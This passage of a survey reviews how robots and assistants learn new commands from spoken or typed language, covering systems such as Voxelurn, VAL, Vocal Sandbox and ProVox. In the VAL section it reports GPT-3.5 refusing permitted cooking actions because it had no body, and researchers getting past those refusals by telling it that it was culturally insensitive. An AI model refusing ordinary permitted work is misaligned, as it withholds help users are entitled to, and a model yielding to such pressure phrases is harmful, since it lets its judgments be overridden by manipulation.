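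Training on short commands is probably not the whole explanation. In the successful systems, the coach could see the result of each command and try another, whereas the reruns used a single sentence fixed in advance. Someone who says "a bit to the left" can say it again if the arm moves only a centimeter. CoachSI and Steerable Policies also replaced the task instruction with the command, while the failed corrections came after the instruction. But π0.7 receives both the task and the current step, so replacing the instruction can't be essential.

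The person teaching must therefore use phrases the robot has practiced, which ordinary English phrases may not be. The retrained WidowX models had practice with "move right" and hardly any with "by the green end", though the two seem equally simple to a person. Yell At Your Robot dealt with the problem by recording the corrections its developers wanted to give. A user at home can't do that, and usually has no list of the phrases that will work. Rephrasing a command also won't help if the robot has never practiced the movement it needs.

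### When the coach stops talking

A robot can follow a coach's instruction without learning from it. In Yell At Your Robot, a spoken command only briefly overrode the high-level policy. Without further training, the robot would have needed the same correction on the next attempt. During a task, Gemini could learn from its earlier commands to the WidowX arm, but the arm's own policy did not change.

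To retain what the coach taught, Yell At Your Robot saved each command with the images from when the coach gave it, and used this data to train the upper policy, which chooses commands. The upper policy then began to issue corrections itself, such as a command to open the gripper wider before retrying a grasp. The success rate without human help rose by 15 to 45 percentage points, depending on the task and stage, although the lower policy had not changed.

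RT-H needed 30 corrected episodes for each of its eight tasks to raise its average success rate from 40% to 63%. Belkhale and colleagues also trained an older model, RT-2, on the same number of episodes in which a person had steered the arm by hand, and its average fell from 25% to 13%. They suspect that the hand-steered movements were too different from the model's earlier training data. The typed corrections avoided this problem because the robot's own policy had produced every movement. RT-H got worse at one task because, after picking up a packet of oatmeal, it kept predicting "close gripper".

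CoachSI also trained the robot to link the coached behavior to a single instruction. Before training, Tao and colleagues replaced the coach's step-by-step commands in the successful runs with the original task instruction. Average success was 59.3% with this replacement and 51.7% without it. The robot therefore learned to carry out several steps from one instruction, much as a cook does on hearing "make a roux". However, that instruction could already spell out the steps, as in the croissant task, where it mentions both the pan and the stove. The experiment did not test whether the robot could learn a new name for a series of steps.

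All this takes repeated coaching and a training run, while a cook may need to hear the steps only once. Saving the coach's commands as a list and replaying them would be much quicker, but it worked less well when Shi and colleagues tried it. With the best sequence of commands they had seen the robot use, success was up to 30 points lower than with the upper policy before it had learned from any corrections. The robot was given the next command even when it had failed at the last one.

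## How does a definition given in words become a reusable command?

A saved list of steps covers only the case it came from. When a chef explains a roux with 30 grams of butter and 30 grams of flour, the cook knows without being told that the amounts can change but the flour can't be replaced. A program that stores the chef's steps has to work out from one example which parts may be different next time. If it keeps everything fixed, the user has to teach the roux again for 50 grams, but if it lets everything vary, it may accept sugar in place of flour.

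*Look-up and Adapt* (Lu, Arabshahi and colleagues, 2019) calls this problem *one-shot semantic parsing*. A *semantic parser* turns a sentence into a small program, and "one-shot" means the parser gets a single example of the new command.

LIA, an email assistant that people taught by typing, was an early attempt to turn spelled-out instructions into reusable commands. *Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) gives a dialogue in which a user types "forward charlie" and LIA can't parse it. LIA asks what to do first, and the user tells it to create a new email, fill in the recipient, subject and body, and send it. LIA then compares the new command with the program it has made from these steps. Charlie appears in both, so LIA replaces the name with a blank, and the user can use the command to forward the next email to Bob.

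Of 123 people who tried LIA, 50 finished all the tasks. No task required teaching LIA new commands, but 46 of the 50 taught it some and reused them. Azaria and colleagues estimate that teaching saved the finishers 39% of their time, counting 14 seconds for every step they didn't have to type. Programming experience was almost unrelated to how much they gained.

### A core language that users can't redefine

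*Naturalizing a Programming Language via Interactive Learning* (Wang, Ginn and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to building, where a definition can be much larger. In its program, Voxelurn, people type commands to make palm trees, castles and monsters out of colored cubes on a three-dimensional grid.

Voxelurn starts with a core language of fewer than 100 grammar rules. The language has commands to add, remove and move cubes, along with "repeat", "if" and "while". Most commands act on the current *selection*, which works like a cursor but can cover many positions at once. For example, "select has color red; add yellow top; remove" puts yellow cubes on top of the red ones and then deletes the red ones.

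Users can add to the core language but can't change it. When Wang and colleagues left the core unprotected, "red" could come to mean many different colors, and the ambiguity spread uncontrollably, since any later definition that used the word would also be ambiguous.

A definition in Voxelurn has a *head*, the new phrase, and a *body*, a sequence of phrases that Voxelurn can already parse. Users create definitions as they build:

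1. The user types a phrase, and Voxelurn lists the programs it could stand for.
2. The user looks at what each program would build and picks one, which Voxelurn runs.
3. If there are no candidates, or the user rejects them all, Voxelurn asks for a definition. The phrase becomes the head, and the user types the body one phrase at a time.
4. If a phrase in the body is also new, the user defines that phrase in the same way.

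"Add palm tree", for instance, is defined by three phrases: "brown trunk height 3", "go to top of tree" and "add leaves here". None of these is in the core language either. The trunk phrase depends on "add brown top 3 times", which depends on the core command "repeat 3 [add brown top]". Users can also build something first and name it afterwards, as the Architects in the tower experiments tended to do.

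A phrase used to define a new command may be ambiguous. "Move forward" could mean shifting the selection or shifting the cubes, so Voxelurn makes the user choose one meaning before the phrase goes into the definition. Otherwise the new command would have all the possible meanings of every phrase in its definition.

### Two rules from one definition

Suppose a user types "add red top times 3" and defines it as "repeat 3 [add red top]". Voxelurn can parse all of the definition (the body) but only pieces of the new command (the head), because "times" is new. It then looks for *matches*, pieces of the head whose meaning also occurs in the body.

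| Match | Category |
| --- | --- |
| red | Color (C) |
| top | Direction (D) |
| 3 | Number (N) |
| add red top | Action (A) |

Voxelurn can't replace all four with blanks, since "red" and "top" lie inside "add red top". It therefore looks for *packings*, which are sets of matches that don't overlap and leave no room for another match. There are two here. One contains "red", "top" and "3", and the other contains "add red top" and "3". Replacing the matches in both the head and the body gives one grammar rule for each packing:

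$$A \to \text{add } C\ D \text{ times } N \;:\; \lambda C D N.\ \text{repeat } N\ [\text{add } C\ D]$$

$$A \to A \text{ times } N \;:\; \lambda A N.\ \text{repeat } N\ [A]$$

The part before the colon is the pattern of words that now counts as an action, and the part after it is the program to run. The letters after $\lambda$ are the blanks to fill in. Deriving rules like these from examples is called *grammar induction*.

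Both rules cover "add blue left times 5", but only the second covers "move left times 4", or "add green monster times 2" once someone has defined a green monster. The user has in effect written two functions with arguments, without declaring any arguments or knowing what an argument is.

A value can become a blank only if it appears in both the head and the body, so how flexible the command is depends on the wording of the head. If the head were "stack it up" and the body stayed the same, no value could be replaced, and the command would always add three red cubes.

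### When the largest match is wrong

The second rule is more general, so it might seem best always to replace the largest match. Wang and colleagues give a counterexample. A user defines "add red left and here" as "add red left; add red", meaning one red cube to the left and another at the current position. The largest match is "add red left", and replacing it gives this rule:

```
A and here  →  A; add red
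```

"Add blue top and here" would then put a blue cube on top and a red one at the current position. The second "red" in the body depends on the first, but the rule has hidden the first inside a larger blank. Replacing "add red", the match that covers the most words of the body, also generalizes incorrectly. The right rule replaces only "red" and "left":

```
add C D and here  →  add C D; add C
```

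LIA's method would have made this mistake, because it throws away any match that lies inside a larger one.

Voxelurn instead gives each match $d$ a score and chooses the packing $P$ with the highest total:

$$P^\star = \arg\max_{P} \sum_{d \in P} \text{score}(d)$$

Each time a user picks a result from the list, Voxelurn adjusts the weights behind its scores to make the interpretations that produced that result more likely. If a rule keeps producing results that nobody wants, its score falls, and the same definition may lead to a different rule next time. The weights also depend on who wrote a rule. The author with the most negative weight had defined many commands consisting of a single short word.

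As a precaution, Voxelurn always adds the rule that replaces only colors, numbers and directions, whatever the scores. This is the right rule in the example, but a coincidence could still make it generalize wrongly. If someone defines "red wall 3" by stacking three rows that each happen to be three cubes long, replacing every 3 makes "red wall 5" both taller and longer. The user may have wanted both changes or only the extra height, and there is no way to tell from one example.

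Matching also fails when the new word is only a synonym. If a user defines "move up" as "move top", "up" has no meaning yet and matches nothing. Voxelurn handles such cases by *alignment*. It pairs "move" with "move", which leaves only "up" and "top" unpaired, so it treats "up" as another word for "top". It does this only when the body is a single phrase and no more than one or two words are left over. Longer bodies usually define something new rather than supply a synonym, and each wrong guess would add useless candidates to the list the user has to look through.

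### Three days of building

Wang and colleagues recruited 70 people who had used some of the core language to copy a fixed structure. Of these, 42 went on to build whatever they liked in 30-minute tasks. They all taught the same copy of Voxelurn, so everyone could use each person's definitions.

Over three days, users built 230 structures and wrote 2,495 definitions. The average definition body had 6.5 phrases, and the longest had 96. Voxelurn derived 2,817 rules from the definitions, so it was probably unusual for one definition to yield two rules. Of all the commands that users accepted, 72.9% relied on language that users had taught Voxelurn, and this rose to 85.9% for the last 10,000.

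The 85.9% includes every phrase outside the core language, even abbreviations. Builders constantly move the selection, and people shortened "select left" to "l" or "<". The figure is good evidence that people preferred their own wording, but weaker evidence that they were using procedures. Programs also became longer relative to the phrases that called them, which suggests some use of procedures, because abbreviating a single core command could raise that ratio only up to a point. People also had unusual reasons to teach, since the researchers gave daily prizes for structures such as castles and dancers and paid bonuses to people whose definitions others used.

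The language became more ambiguous as it grew. A phrase had one interpretation at the start but an average of 8.73 over the whole study, and users accepted only 57% of the commands they tried.

Some definitions did not generalize. In the head "3 tall 9 wide white tower centered here", the numbers didn't match those in the body. This can easily happen, since someone centering a tower nine cubes wide might build four cubes to each side and never type a 9. Voxelurn also failed on "black 10x10x10 frame" because it didn't split "10x10x10" into separate numbers.

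The larger definitions tended to be whole objects with no blanks, such as "dancer". This resembles the tower experiments, where a name referred to a whole tower and the Architect gave its position separately. In Voxelurn, the selection can supply the position, but users can't ask for a taller dancer because the definition has no blank for height.

In the palm tree example, "go to top of tree" selects the highest brown cube, so the leaves would go on the wrong tree if the scene contained a taller brown one. Voxelurn can restrict a command to the selected cubes, but most people wouldn't think to ask for that, so it generates versions with and without the restriction and learns from users' choices which they prefer. The restricted version received the most positive weights.

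### Voxelurn on the five tests

Users teach Voxelurn new commands in words as they work, and can use those commands in later definitions. One user built a deer from taught commands for its head, antlers, body and legs. The commands last because they are stored as rules in a grammar, and later users in the study relied on earlier users' rules. Nobody tested reuse after a gap longer than the study's three days.

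The results are mixed for new objects and numbers, because many of the larger commands have no blanks.

Commands are also only partly predictable. Users see what a command will build before they accept it, which SHRDLU's user did not. But the preview covers only one case and doesn't show the rules behind it, so someone who has taught a command with "red" has to try "blue" to find out whether it works.

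All this was easier because Voxelurn has no robot. "Add red" can't drop the cube, and no wall gets in the way.

### A definition that works only in this room

*Precise but Natural Specifications for Robot Tasks* (Gavran, Boldt and colleagues, 2018) presents Flipper, which applies the method to a robot that moves through rooms and picks up colored shapes. The robot was simulated, but its commands could fail. Flipper's core language lets a user name a place to visit and places to avoid on the way, and a planning program finds the route. The body of a definition can therefore contain What-level instructions, which still work when the furniture has moved. If part of a command is impossible, Flipper does the rest and prints a warning, unless the user has asked for all or nothing.

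Users often define a command in a way that works only from the robot's current position. For example, if a red triangle is just to the robot's right, a user might define "visit red triangle" as "move right", which fails when the triangle is somewhere else. Voxelurn's method can't fix this because "red" and "triangle" don't appear in the body of the definition, "move right".

Flipper gets around this by rewriting the body. It generates other definitions that have the same effect in the current room, such as going to square [4, 0], to any item, to a red item, or to an item that is red and a triangle. It then ranks them by how well they fit the parser's model and how close their wording is to the head. Here the last one ranks highest, so the user can now also say "visit blue circle".

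This is a good use of the head, since people usually mention what matters to them, but it is still a guess. In another case, a user defined "pick items is blue" by picking up a blue item twice, and Flipper changed this to picking up every blue item. The user probably meant this, but when there are exactly two blue items, picking up two has the same effect as picking up every one.

Gavran and colleagues had 31 people do 21 tasks. One group could use only the core language, another could add definitions, and a third could also use definitions written by an expert and by others in the group. In the commands that Flipper could parse, the second group used 50% fewer words and symbols, and the third 58% fewer, than the first group. People in the third group used other people's definitions more than their own, often without realizing that these weren't part of the core language.

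All 31 participants could program, and Gavran and colleagues conclude that the method helps only people with some programming experience. LIA's users did well without programming experience, perhaps because their definitions were sequences of steps with no loops or conditions. The follow-up paper, *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020), presents a method that combines sentences with examples and a few questions to the user.

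### From the spoon to the table

A grammar rule applies only to the exact words in it and any synonyms the system has aligned with them. Someone who has taught "wash the coffee mug" and then says "clean the mug" has to teach the command again. *Learning Adaptive Language Interfaces through Decomposition* (Karamcheti, Sadigh and Liang, 2020) therefore uses a neural network to determine whether two phrases are similar enough to share a program. If no stored phrase is close enough, the simulated household robot replies that it doesn't understand.

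In their system, every object named in the head of a definition becomes a blank. If the user teaches "wash the coffee mug" by sending the robot to the mug, then to the sink, and so on, the mug becomes a blank and the sink stays fixed, because only the mug is in the head. "Wash the tomato" then works immediately. But a robot that has learned "wash the spoon" will respond to "wash the table" by trying to put the table in the sink, because the definition doesn't limit the blank to objects that fit.

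Most of the 20 users benefited little from teaching the robot. By the fifth task they were still typing about one phrase for every action it took. In one task that needed at least 12 actions, though, three users got down to about one phrase for every five actions. This fits the formula for the towers, in which a new name is worth adding only if it saves enough steps. Karamcheti and colleagues also blame a lack of transparency. Users couldn't see what the robot had learned from a definition, and after a mistake they went back to commands they were sure of.

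### Parts that adapt to the house

A palm tree in Voxelurn has the same shape wherever it stands, apart from any blanks. In *Neural Abstructions*, Burns, Manning and Fei-Fei (2021) wanted commands that adjust to their surroundings. Their users modified houses in the video game Minecraft by typing to an agent. For each of 26 labels, such as "roof", "fence" and "window", a neural network had learned from existing houses to predict where the next block should go, given the blocks already there. The command "build a wall" can therefore produce a different wall on each house.

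The user can set where the network starts and how many blocks it places ("tiny" means 2 and "huge" means 100), or give it a few blocks to continue from. For example, a user can define "build a skylight" as "build a tiny window on top of the roof", which makes the window network place two glass blocks starting from the roof. Similarly, a fence on the roof can serve as the railing of a rooftop patio. Each definition creates a new kind of object without further training.

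The new commands are less flexible than Voxelurn's because they have no blanks to fill in. Burns and colleagues compare a new phrase as a whole with the stored ones, which they say is essentially a dictionary lookup with so little data. One published definition is for "build a large skylight", which Voxelurn might have derived from the original skylight by treating the size as a blank. Another, "destroy all", lists eight house parts and works only on houses with exactly those parts.

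The study was small, with 4 users in the main task and 191 exchanges. Taught commands made up 27.7% of the exchanges, although the researchers had told users the aim was to teach new commands. All the users said their commands transferred to a second house, but the researchers' own examples varied widely in quality.

### Finding the blanks by comparison

Language models now do much of the work of turning a definition into a command. In Vocal Sandbox, a language model converts the user's explanation into a function with arguments. However, *ProVox* (2025) points out that breaking commands into known steps still takes the user substantial effort.

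*SkillComposer* (Woods and Seifi, 2026) creates new commands without using definitions. A language model writes a program for each request to a simulated care robot, a second model checks it, and the system saves the programs that pass. An algorithm named Stitch then searches the saved programs for sequences worth turning into single commands, much as the tower model did. If one program puts a banana on the plate and another puts a peach there, the new command keeps the plate fixed and leaves a blank for the fruit. The system did learn a command called `place_object_on_plate`.

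Several similar requests give better evidence of what varies than a single definition does, but the system has to collect them first. The user also has less control. A language model names the commands, and the system recomputes the whole set after each accepted request, so a command may change without the user asking.

In tests on multi-step feeding requests, the learned commands cut the average program from 10.4 calls to 5.5, and the robot succeeded about as often (100% against 98%). But on requests that involved spatial relations, it succeeded 40% of the time with the learned commands and 76% without them. Twelve people with little or no programming experience then used the full system to rearrange objects on a table. They needed an average of 1.9 requests, compared with 5.8 with a plain language model. Some of that difference must come from the second model's checks, because the plain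 version lacked those as well as the learned commands. In the earlier tests, learned commands without the checks barely raised the success rate.

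## What happens when people teach a robot new commands by talking to it?

Voxelurn's users could take their time over a definition because it wasn't holding up a job. Someone working beside a robot tends to discover a missing command in the middle of a job, and has to explain it before the job can continue. Researchers call this kind of teaching *interactive task learning*, in which a machine learns a whole task from a person through ordinary interaction, usually while carrying the task out. They were working on it well before language models. Mohan and colleagues' robot arm, for example, learns "red" and "move" from an instructor without using a language model.

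### An arm that asks about words it doesn't know

The arm's software runs on Soar, a general design for AI agents with separate memories for facts, past events and rules for how to act. When Soar has no rule for what to do next, it reaches an *impasse* and sets up a smaller problem to solve first. This agent often tries to solve the smaller problem by asking the instructor a question.

The answer to one of the agent's questions can contain another word it doesn't know. In the lesson on "store", the agent asks what the goal is, and the answer includes the unknown word "in". The agent sets the question about storing aside, learns "in" from an example on the table, and then returns to the first question. Because the agent keeps track of its unfinished questions, the instructor doesn't have to plan the order of the lessons.

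To learn an adjective such as "orange", the agent asks whether the word describes color, size or shape, then links it to camera values as it does with "red". To learn a preposition, it stores how two objects may line up along each of three axes and how far apart they may be. If the instructor places a square directly to the left of a circle and says that it is "left of" the circle, the agent records that the square is further left and aligned with the circle in the other two directions. From two more examples, with the square a little in front of the circle and then a little behind it, the agent learns that the front-to-back position can vary. When it later places a block to the left of something, it uses the average distance between the objects in the examples.

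For each verb, the agent stores the form of the command ("store" plus an object), the goal (that object is in the pantry), and rules for choosing each primitive action. To learn the rules, it has the instructor talk it through one case. It then replays the case from memory, simulates the effect of each step, and works out which steps the goal depended on.

This is better than saving the list of steps. In the tests, the instructions included useless actions at random, and the arm sometimes started with the block already in its gripper. The agent still carried out all its test commands correctly. An agent following a saved list would have repeated the useless actions and tried to pick up a block the arm was already holding.

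| Kind of word | What the agent stores | Examples needed, on average | Correct in tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Color | Link to a region of color values | 1 per color | 100% |
| Size | Link to a region of size values | 1.5 per size | 100% |
| Shape | Link to a region of shape values | 12.9 per shape | 96% |
| Preposition | Allowed alignments and distances | 3.2 per preposition | 94% |
| Verb | Form of the command, goal, rules for choosing primitives | 1.3 per command | 100% |

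The agent needed few examples, but it had a lot of help. Every block was a single color, the table had four named locations, and programmers had already chosen which features of color, size and shape the camera software would measure. A verb's goal had to be an arrangement of objects that the camera could see, so the agent could learn "store" and "discard" but not "stir".

The agent also read sentences with a fixed dictionary and grammar, so people had to learn which words and sentence structures it accepted. Rosie, a later Soar system, could learn games like tic-tac-toe, but it might ask its teacher, "What are the verb and parameter arguments associated with this action?"

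Researchers still use failures to decide what to teach. In *Learning to Assemble Novel Structures with Unfamiliar Parts under Semantic Constraints* (2026), an agent builds structures from parts it may not know. If it asks "Is there a dumper?", the teacher shows it a labeled example. If it picks up the wrong part and says what it meant to join, the teacher corrects the name of the part. If it joins two parts that fit but don't belong together, the teacher states a rule.

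### A language model to read the sentences

*VAL* (Lawley and MacLellan, 2023) kept the questions and replaced the grammar with a language model. VAL learns to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game set in a kitchen. It starts with two primitive actions, moving to something and pressing the space bar. In one dialogue, a user tells it to cook an onion, VAL asks how, and the user says to get an onion, put it in the pot and turn the pot on. VAL then asks how to get an onion, and the user says to go to the onion and hit space. The questions continue until every step is broken down into those two actions. VAL stores the result as a tree, with "cook" at the top and moves and key presses at the bottom.

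An ordinary program runs this process and calls the language model only for narrow tasks. The model splits a sentence into steps, matches each step to a known action, fills in the objects, and names any new action. It also identifies which objects can vary, so that a command taught with onions also works with tomatoes. When Lawley and MacLellan used a language model for the whole process, it produced plausible steps that don't exist in the game, such as washing the knife.

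In a test of VAL, 12 people tried to teach it to make onion soup. Nine got it to deliver the soup, two got it to cook the soup but not serve it, and one did neither. Software crashes stopped two of the three who didn't finish. Users approved 93% of the model's decisions about how to split sentences, 88% of its choices of objects, and 81% of its decisions about what may vary. They approved 82% of its matches between steps and known actions with GPT-3.5, and 97% with GPT-4.

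Even at these fairly high success rates, users have to make many corrections. If the errors were independent, the model would get all three steps (splitting, matching and choosing objects) right about 79% of the time, using GPT-4's rate for matching ($0.93 \times 0.97 \times 0.88$), and making soup takes many phrases. Ten of the 12 people used the undo button, and the median number of uses was six. Users also had to confirm each of VAL's decisions, partly so that the researchers could measure them, and many found this tedious.

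Some problems came from the models of the time. GPT-3.5 often refused to choose cooking actions because, as an AI, it had no body. Lawley and MacLellan had the program detect these refusals and reply that the model was being culturally insensitive, after which it usually chose an action. The program detected 29 refusals from GPT-3.5 and none from GPT-4.

Other problems were more about what users thought VAL could do. Two people began with "I want to teach you to", and VAL took this as a request to perform an action called "teach". Another tried to change one step of a plan, which VAL couldn't do. A list on the screen showed every action VAL had learned, and most people found it easy to understand, but it didn't show what they could say. All the users were experienced programmers, so people without that background might have had more trouble.

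VAL's study covered only fixed sequences of steps. Kim, He and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations*, had 20 non-programmers teach soccer tactics, which depend on conditions. Participants wore a mixed-reality headset and acted out a tactic among virtual players while explaining it aloud. In the paper's example, the user lures a defender to one side and receives the ball, then passes if the defender follows and shoots if not. A vision-language model turns the two cases into one program with a branch. The system draws the decisions as a diagram and acts out the tactic with its own narration, so the user never has to read code. Participants corrected the programs to match what they meant, but the programs moved virtual players, not a robot.

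### "Can you pack the candy in the bag?"

*Vocal Sandbox* (Grannen, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of teaching on a real robot arm that shares a table with its user. The user presses a button and speaks, and GPT-3.5 Turbo plans the arm's actions from a library of functions. The library starts with functions such as `goto`, which moves the gripper above an object, and `pickup`.

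Suppose the user asks the robot to pack the candy in the bag. The library has nothing called "pack", so the planner can't produce a valid program. The robot says that it isn't sure how to pack and asks the user to teach it. The user answers, "Pick up the candy; go above the bag; drop it." The planner can already translate each of these phrases, and the system combines them into a new function:

```
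def pack(obj: ObjectRef) -> None:
    """Retrieve the object and place it in the gift bag."""
    pickup(obj)
    goto(GIFT_BAG)
    release()
```

The function has a name, a type (it takes one object and returns nothing), an English description, and a body. The planner uses the description to determine whether `pack` suits a later request. The user mentioned both the candy and the bag, but the function made only the candy a parameter, which other objects can replace, and kept the bag fixed. "Pack the toy car" will therefore work immediately, but packing something in a box will not.

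The robot needs different help with "Grab the green toy car". The planner maps "grab" to `pickup`, which takes an object, so it infers that "green toy car" is an object's name. The robot can already pick things up, so instead of listing steps, the user clicks on the car in a camera image to show what the name refers to, and the system adds the name to its library. With "pack", the unknown word was the action itself, so the planner had no function from which to infer what kind of information was missing, and it asked for steps.

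A screen shows both the plan and the location the robot has identified for the object in the image. If the robot packs a ball instead of the candy, the user can see whether the planner chose the wrong object or the vision software identified the wrong location. The user needs to click only to correct the second kind of mistake. Vision mistakes were common. The software, which Grannen and colleagues trained on just 25 images, found the right spot for 69% of the requests in their study, compared with 16% for a version of GPT-4 that could process images.

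### Four gift bags, three ways

In that study, eight people with no expertise in robotics assembled gift bags with the arm's help. Each bag held candy, Play-Doh, a toy car and a card on which the person had to handwrite a 96-word script. The robot was most useful if it could pack the other items without needing much attention while the person wrote. Everyone assembled four bags with each of three versions of the system. The full version could learn commands and objects, another could learn only commands, and the last could learn neither.

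In 23 hours with the robot, the participants taught it 17 new commands, about two each. Grannen and colleagues report in their November 2024 preprint that the full version needed 22.1% less supervision than the others, carried out 19.7% more skills per spoken command, and had 67.1% fewer failures when executing skills.

Teaching commands in words probably contributed little to the drop in failures. The full version failed significantly less often than a version that could also learn commands but didn't let users correct how the robot located objects. Teaching commands more plausibly explains the number of skills per sentence, because a single taught command, "pack the candy", sets off three skills.

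Even there, the lesson added only a little to what the robot could do. From the start, the planner could turn "place the candy in the gift bag" into the same three steps that the user had to explain for "pack", so the user mainly gained a convenient word. A current language model would very likely understand "pack" without being taught, so a user would only need to teach the word if they meant something particular by it.

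The preprint of *Vocal Sandbox* and the abstract of its 2025 proceedings version report different user ratings. In the preprint, users preferred the full system by 20.6% for ease of use, 10.8% for helpfulness and 13.9% for overall performance. The abstract gives 31.2%, 13.0% and 18.2%, and omits the figures for failures and for skills per command. Only eight people rated the system, so neither set is precise. In the preprint, the full system had no significant advantage in predictability or trust. Grannen and colleagues suggest that a robot becomes slightly less predictable when it does more by itself.

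Such results also depend on how much the researchers built beforehand. A user can define "pack" in three phrases only because `pickup` already works on candy and toy cars. Grannen and colleagues say their approach struggles with tasks that need finer movement, such as helping someone bathe. Woods and Seifi saw a milder form of this problem with their simulated care robot. When novices had it feed a person, which often required small final corrections, they succeeded 67% of the time with the full system and 75% with the plain language model.

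The most ambitious use of Vocal Sandbox was a stop-motion film with LEGO figures. One of the researchers arranged the figures while the robot moved the camera. When the researcher asked for a tracking shot around the Hulk, the robot had not yet learned to do one, so the researcher taught it by guiding its arm through the movement once. The robot could then follow a request to push in on Loki and track around the tower. It could also pan slowly, over 30 frames, or quickly, over 8. After two hours, the researcher and the robot had made a 52-second film of 232 frames, 43% of them shot using camera movements the researcher had taught.

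The film has much more reuse than the gift bags, with new commands built on earlier ones and applied to different objects and speeds. But the teacher had helped build the system and had a good idea of what it could learn.

### Teaching before the work starts

With Vocal Sandbox, work stops whenever the robot has to be taught something. *ProVox*, a 2025 follow-up by some of the same researchers, moves the teaching to before the work begins. The user types a goal, such as packing the children's lunches with Skittles and Rice Krispies treats, then tries out requests and reads the planner's answers before the robot moves. If an answer is wrong, the user can define a command by giving it a name and a description and picking its steps from a menu. Once the work begins, the robot suggests the next step ("Should I pack the Skittles next?") and waits for the user to agree.

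Nine people used both ProVox and Vocal Sandbox to pack three lunch bags while making the sandwiches themselves. They took an average of 11.63 minutes with ProVox, 38.7% less than the 18.98 minutes they took with Vocal Sandbox. The ProVox average leaves out the 5.58 minutes they spent preparing the system. With preparation included, ProVox took 17.21 minutes, only 9% less than Vocal Sandbox.

As with the tower names, the benefit depends on how often a person will use the result. ProVox saved about 2.5 minutes per bag. If that rate held, the total time saved would exceed the preparation time during the third bag, and a family that packs lunches every day would save far more. But ProVox combined teaching in advance with suggestions from the robot, and the times don't show how much each contributed. The participants were between 25 and 28 years old and had some experience with robots, so they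 may have done the preparation faster than most people would.

A separate survey tested how differently people define the same job. The researchers showed 26 people a 26-second video of a robot bagging a bottle of lotion, a pen and some candy. Each person then had 20 minutes to set up ProVox to repeat this task with as few instructions as possible. Together they defined 39 commands and gave them 33 different names. The most common name, "pack", appeared five times and referred to at least three different sequences of steps.

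People had also varied in how they named towers, but there both partners could see the finished shape. Two versions of "pack" can leave the candy in the same bag but differ in what the user has to say or check along the way. In one of ProVox's examples, a user who doesn't quite trust the robot splits the job in two so he can check its position over an object before it picks anything up. Another user's "pack" would remove that pause. A household robot with one shared library would need to know who was speaking so it could use that person's version of "pack".

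The survey also tested which part of the preparation helps the planner. Given both the person's goal and their commands, the planner proposed an average of 8.96 actions that matched the video. The average was 3.88 with only the goal, 2.76 with only the commands, and 0.44 with neither. The commands don't state what the user is trying to achieve, which is what the Soar agent's first question about "store" was meant to find out.

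### Does the robot still know the command next week?

A robot can easily keep a function like `pack` for years, since it is only a few lines of text, but the robot may still fail to use it. The planner has to match a request, which may be worded differently, to the right function in a growing library. The user also has to remember having taught the function. Neither the gift-bag study nor the lunch-bag study tested what happens when someone returns to a taught command after days or weeks.

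Woods and Seifi warn that a language model may use learned commands less well as their number grows. Their system learns at most ten at a time, and they suggest that a larger one should retrieve only the commands relevant to each request. Changing an old command is also risky. *Robotic Ultra-Long-Horizon Manipulation Skills via Human-guided Lifelong Code Generation* (2025) describes a system that saves user-corrected code as reusable skills. When the system extends a skill, it instructs the language model to "try to preserve the previous functionality". This is sensible, but only retesting the old uses would show whether the model had succeeded.

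The best evidence on whether assistants remember the procedures they are taught comes from software assistants, which don't have to grip objects. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 invented users through 25 sessions each. A user explains a procedure once, such as how to post an update in a messaging app, and leaves the details out of later requests. Most of the tasks also depend on personal information that may have changed since the explanation, such as who lives in the house.

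When the researchers supplied the right memories, the assistant completed 83.9% of the tasks that involved operating applications. With the built-in memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it completed 22.4%. With long stretches of the history in its input, it completed 21.5%. So the assistant could carry out most of the procedures but usually failed to recall what it needed.

Early on, 59.8% of failures involved the connection between a procedure and the facts about the user that determine how to apply it, and this share rose to 72.9% in later sessions. A memory manager that the researchers trained for the purpose raised overall success from 20.6% with Claude Code's memory to 40.8%, though most attempts still failed.

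Most tests with robots involve something simpler than learning a procedure. *What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026), for example, includes fetching the mug that a user earlier said was theirs. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (2025) comes closer to testing procedures because it also covers routines such as "my remote work setup", where several objects each have a place. In that study, a language model controlled a simulated robot with perfect vision and reliable skills. It first did each task with full instructions, then had to repeat it using only a short request and its memory of the first time.

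| Model | Full instructions | From one memory | From two memories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% |

The models did well with personal names for single objects, and most of the drop in performance on the one-memory tasks came from routines. The models often relied on common sense for these, even though the researchers made sure the right memory was always among the five they received. Asked for an "afternoon refresh setup", one model inferred that this probably meant a jug and a cup. That happened to be correct, but the same approach led to mistakes with other routines.

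This could easily happen with "pack", because language models have learned the word's ordinary meaning very well. A stored function protects against this only if the planner calls it, and the planner may write its own version instead. These models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better at following a remembered routine. However, the results for software assistants from October 2026 suggest that the problem persists.

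The meaning of a name can also change. *Personalizing Embodied Multimodal Large Language Model Agents over Long-term User Interactions* (Lee, Park and Lee, 2026) tested this in simulated houses, where an agent had to use the most recent meaning of an object's name. Its method, which organizes past conversations into linked facts about each object, raised GPT-5's success rate from 4.6% with no history to 13.5%. The best result was 28.1%, with a Gemini model that had reached 23.3% with no history. The agent also had to navigate the house, so the low rates don't measure memory alone.

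Researchers are only beginning to study the same people over repeated visits. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a plan for people with no background in robotics or computer science to visit a realistic home three times and teach a robot household tasks they choose. They will teach by demonstration, not by explaining the tasks in words.

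## What has to be shown because it cannot be said?

A definition in words, like the one that taught Vocal Sandbox's robot to "pack", can reorder primitives, repeat them or attach conditions to them, but it can't add new ones.

How much has to be shown depends on the size of the primitives. With commands as small as RoboDawn's, a sentence can describe many movements, as long as they are slow and somebody knows the distances. Tossing a pancake is harder to describe. A policy that sends 50 commands per second to an arm with seven joints produces 350 numbers for a one-second toss. Nobody knows what those numbers should be, and advice like "flick your wrist" supplies almost none of them.

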